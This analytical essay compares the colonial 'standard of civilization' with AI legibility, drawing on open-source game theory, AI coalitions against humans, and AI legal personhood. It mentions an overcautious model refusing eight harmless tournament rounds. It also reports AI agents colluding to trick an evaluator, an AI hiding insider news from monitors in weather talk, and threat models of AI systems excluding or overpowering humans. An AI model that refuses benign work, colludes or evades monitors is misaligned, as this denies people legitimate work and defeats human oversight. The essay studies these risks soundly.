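Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to make agreements that exclude humans. They think the systems will trust one another's promises because they can inspect one another, and that humans will have no way to join in. Legibility is the degree to which others can inspect or predict how a party will act, and so rely on its commitments. Like the standard of civilization, it is a condition that weaker parties may have to meet before stronger ones treat them as equals. It may likewise be necessary for cooperation, or only a convenient reason to exclude someone.

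### The colonial comparison

The comparison with European empires arose in an argument about law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared humans in an age of vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbors who respect their property. He thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" and with humans.

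The programmer Wei Dai disagreed in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He expected AI systems to coordinate far more easily than people, for example by merging their utility functions, the numerical scales that express each system's preferences, and then acting as a single agent. Systems that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so there would be no shared law to protect humans.

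A reader of Dai's post compared Hanson's hope to that of an imaginary prophet in a Native American nation. The prophet sees that Europeans keep the peace among themselves with laws, and he advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. The reader thought the prophet would have been disastrously wrong.

This is too sweeping as history. Jaja of Opobo relied on a treaty and lost his kingdom, and Hawaii lost its independence despite several treaties. But Japan and Siam worked within the same legal system and got rid of the foreign courts on their soil, and rivalry between Britain and France helped keep Hawaii independent for fifty years. The comparison still shows that peace among strong parties need not extend to weaker ones.

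Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects superintelligences (systems far more capable than any human) to cooperate with one another because each can reason about the others' code. Humans cannot do that reliably, so they would be left out of the arrangement even if the superintelligences had very different goals from one another.

Another version of the argument depends less on code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a tribe that meets colonizers from two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so each uses the tribe's offer to get a better one from its enemy, and they divide the territory. The tribe loses because it "can't get to the negotiation table". The powers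 at the Berlin Conference divided their claims with no African government present, which fits the story well. But this is a problem of access, and even a perfectly legible party can be excluded from negotiations.

### How one program can trust another

The claim about code comes from a branch of game theory that studies players who can read each other's strategies. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so in a single game two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

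Suppose that each player instead submits a program that reads the other's program before it chooses. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe two ways in which such programs can cooperate:

- CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to anything else gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.
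- DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies might seem stuck, since each is waiting for proof about the other, but earlier researchers proved that they cooperate if the permitted length is large enough.

CliqueBot and DupocBot differ much as the racial-hierarchy and reciprocity readings of the standard of civilization do. CliqueBot tests for likeness, so it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one variable with a different name. DupocBot tests for conduct, so a program of any origin can pass if DupocBot can prove that it will cooperate. An argument that AI systems will cooperate because they are legible to one another therefore needs to specify which kind of test they would use.

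### Whether cooperation needs legibility

People often cooperate without knowing one another's thoughts, relying instead on deposits, repeat business and enforceable contracts. Hanson argued in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that trade, contract, law and treaties require only that others know what behavior to expect and speak languages we can translate. In his view, preventing war and theft depends mostly on ways to make commitments and "monitor key acts". European merchants traded under the Ottoman capitulations for centuries on roughly this basis.

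Experiments with AI agents give his view some support. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules such as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and needs no access to code. But the agents could still read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, so the experiment does not show that a record of past behavior alone would have been enough.

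Legibility does help AI systems cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that received only a probability estimate of what the other program was. More accurate estimates let the programs sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation also survived in a model of evolution. The researchers did not welcome this result, because they used cooperation in the game to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other on behalf of humans.

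The substitutes for legibility require the weaker party to have some leverage. A deposit works only if somebody can keep it, and repeat business helps a seller only if the buyer wants the goods. Hanson assumed that humans would eventually have little to sell. Their safety would then depend almost entirely on law, the safeguard Dai doubted.

A more hopeful proposal is to build the legal framework early and admit AI systems to it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* compares such a framework to the United States Constitution, which set institutions against one another so that none could dominate. If every AI system is a small player among many, each has an interest in keeping the rules. The institute would combine inspection with methods such as limiting what an agent can do, rewarding cooperation and monitoring results. It also describes an experiment that shows how monitoring can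 fail. Researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the stock, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and another AI correctly decoded the remark.

### Whether AI systems would pass

If cooperation requires legibility, AI systems should be legible themselves. Today's systems are neural networks, vast arrays of numbers that even their developers understand poorly. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs coordinating by reading one another's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. It also raises doubts about AIs merging their utility functions, since they seem increasingly likely not to have explicit ones.

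AI systems are already fairly good at reading ordinary programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. Newer models may well do better, but these were short programs written by people, and reading another neural network is much harder.

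AI agents may also cooperate without inspecting one another. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of 2026 incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Game theory would not ordinarily predict such sacrifices. One possible explanation is that agents built from the same model expect one another to think alike, which would be closer to CliqueBot's test than to DupocBot's. If AI systems that cannot read one another cooperate because they are similar, then illegibility is not what excludes humans, since the AI systems are illegible to one another too.

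A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can say that it concerns superintelligences, which might learn to read one another's networks. That is possible, but nobody can test it yet. Until AI systems can read each other's networks, the argument should count against their promises to each other about as much as against human promises.

### Whether humans could pass

Each agent in these experiments was an opaque network that did not publish its own source code but wrote a short, readable program to play on its behalf. Humans cannot publish their source code, but a person could do the same for a particular deal. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" that can bind a player.

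Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested strategies written in plain English. In each round, one player has 60 units and either splits them equally with another player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a document of a page or two that the others can read, and a language model decides what it implies in each case. Glass points out that this lets humans take part. The nine strategies in his first tournament ranged from "always share" to "always take", with several conditional rules in between. The top three were all conditional, and the winner shared only with players who would share in return.

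A human government could write such a document, but its officers could ignore it, as China's officers ignored published rules in the 1920s. In the tournament, the language model applied each text automatically. A readable promise is useful only if something ensures it is kept, so this approach still requires courts or a machine that both sides trust.

Humans could also send AI systems to negotiate for them. But many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. Dai argued in the post that a corrigible system could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. The control that makes a delegate safe for humans would therefore make it less useful as a partner for other AIs. This is a strong objection to merging but a weaker one to ordinary contracts, since governments replace their ambassadors without canceling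 their treaties.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* contains the more basic objection that humans would have to verify that a superintelligent delegate shared their values before they could trust it, and if they could do that they would not be in this predicament. One reply beneath the essay is that systems only partly aligned with humans might still form a coalition with them, as imperfect democracies did in the Second World War. That seems more plausible for systems near the human level, whose work people can partly check.

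The essay also concedes that any superintelligence could teach humans how to take part, but argues that none would want to, because more signatories would mean smaller shares for the rest. If so, legibility is not the deciding factor, since superintelligences would still not want to share with perfectly legible humans.

### What failure should cost, and who decides

Some deals, such as a merger or simultaneous disarmament, require the parties to be able to inspect each other. A party that cannot take part in such a deal can still own property, trade for cash and be safe from attack. Taking all of that away because it failed a test that matters for one kind of agreement would be disproportionate.

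Yudkowsky and others who make the argument, however, predict this outcome but do not defend it. Hedley Bull thought Europeans were justified in withholding membership from states that could not reciprocate, whereas the writers on AI think superintelligences would leave humans out whether or not it was justified. A moral objection to the penalty therefore does not refute them. They need to explain why the strong would take so much more than the failure required, and their explanation is that humans hold resources AI systems want.

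Glass's tournament is a simple model of how this can happen. Two of its nine strategies differ in how they treat players who always share. Cooperation coalition takes from exploiters and from anyone who shares with them, including players who always share. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it shares with players who always share. Glass simulated populations under strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixtures. In about 80 percent of them, Cooperation coalition prospered and the strategy of always sharing nearly vanished. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected that strategy. Cooperation among the main surviving strategies was stable in both cases.

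The document that always shares is as easy to read as a document can be, but it failed because it could not retaliate, and its survival depended on which rule the stronger players adopted. Nine strategies in an artificial game cannot establish how real AI systems would behave, and the proportions depend on the strategies Glass included. But the model shows that the strong can cooperate with each other whether or not their rule lets the weak survive.

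The payoffs also give each player an interest in judging the other to be an exploiter. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit adds less. Receiving 30 units is worth about 3.43, while keeping all 60 instead of 30 adds only 0.68. A player who mistakes a cooperative player for an exploiter and keeps everything therefore gains 0.68, while the cooperative player loses 3.43. Only retaliation in other rounds gives the player making the judgment a reason to be careful. The European powers that judged Chinese courts while profiting from their own privileges were in a similar position.

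In the tournament, Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge with no stake in the outcome and checked its 81 decisions with two other models, which agreed on 79 and 78 of them. But legibility depends on the reader as well as the text. One of the two models, Claude Fable 5, declined eight rounds because its safety filters mistook a harmless strategy for a cybersecurity threat.

### Human conditions for AI legal standing

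Humans now decide the legal standing of AI systems, which puts them in the position European lawyers once held. Most philosophers who have considered the question make moral standing depend on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) propose a different condition, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a person is someone with two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person. They do not think any current system qualifies.

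They see four possible responses:

- add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's definition;
- abandon the definition;
- give AI systems that meet it the same rights and duties as humans;
- count them as persons, but rethink what humans and artificial persons would owe each other.

They tentatively prefer the last. They argue that a liberal state should not base membership on a doctrine that reasonable citizens dispute, such as a theory of consciousness. A sentience requirement would also be easy to abuse, because a judge who wanted to exclude AI systems could always claim that nobody had proved they were sentient, much as Britain could always find that "other considerations" stood in the way of giving up its courts in China.

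Their own condition is closer to reciprocity, since a sense of justice includes being able to accept fair terms and keep them. But unequal terms for different kinds of persons could also resemble the nineteenth century's grades of recognition, depending on the reasons for them. A rule against giving a thousand copies of one system a thousand votes would prevent people from multiplying votes by copying, but that problem would not justify letting an owner delete the copies at will.

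Whether a candidate qualifies also depends heavily on its judges. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think AI systems will acquire the moral powers only if developers deliberately build them in. They also think a person must persist over time, so an instance of a model that runs for a few minutes probably does not qualify. A company could therefore keep its systems from ever becoming persons through how it trains them and how long it lets them run. The treaty powers had a weaker form of this influence over China when they limited the customs revenue it needed for its courts.

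Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* approaches the question of legal standing through security. It uses a standard model in which two parties divide a pot of resources. War destroys some of the resources, so a bargain exists that both parties prefer to fighting. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. Poor legibility makes both problems more likely, and in this case humans cannot read the AI systems.

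But full legibility would not be enough for cooperation, because power can shift. Suppose humans and AI systems are dividing something worth 100, war would cost each side 10, and the AIs have a 30 percent chance of winning. War is worth 20 to the AIs and 60 to humans, so any deal that gives the AIs between 20 and 40 leaves both better off than war. If the AIs' chance of winning later rises to 90 percent, they will demand at least 80. Humans who foresee this shift may prefer to fight now, even if they can read every line of the AIs' code.

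Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities as well as measuring them better. He also suggests giving AI systems citizenship in existing states, or a democratic state of their own, to make peace more likely. The second proposal reverses the order that the functional reading assumes, because membership would come first and help to produce reciprocity, much as the League of Nations hoped when it admitted Ethiopia "on credit". The risk is greater with AI systems, since Ethiopia could not have overpowered the other members.

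### A gap that may be real

The comparison with the standard of civilization is weakest on ability. When Europeans claimed that Asian governments could not apply modern law, Japan and Siam answered with legal reforms that took each of them about thirty years. Both sides had the same human abilities, so either could learn what the other knew. But humans may never be able to check a superintelligence's reasoning, however long they study it. Its illegibility would then be a real obstacle to some agreements, and would fit the functional reading, in which the standard tested reciprocity, better than any nineteenth-century case.

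A very large gap in power would also make bargaining less relevant. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power because models of conflict do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". Hanson argued for law-abiding robots by remarking that people do not much like wild animals, because animals do not obey laws and are hard to form productive relations with. But if robots were far more capable than humans, humans might be in the animals' place.

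A real incapacity does not settle how the stronger party should treat the weaker. The law, for example, protects children because of their incapacity. That kind of guardianship requires a guardian who wants to protect the weaker party or whom someone else can hold to account, and the League's mandates and the treaties of protection in Africa are poor precedents for it.

Humans have one advantage that the colonized peoples lacked, because they are building the other party and writing the first laws it will live under. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises having humans and robots live intermingled, using the same institutions within each group as between them, and minimizing formal differences in how those institutions treat the two. Europeans did nearly the opposite when they set up separate courts for themselves. If Dai is right about merging, shared institutions would last only until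 AI systems no longer needed them. Today's agents are far from merging, and they have learned to cooperate through methods that humans can use too, such as short readable programs and a record of past behavior.
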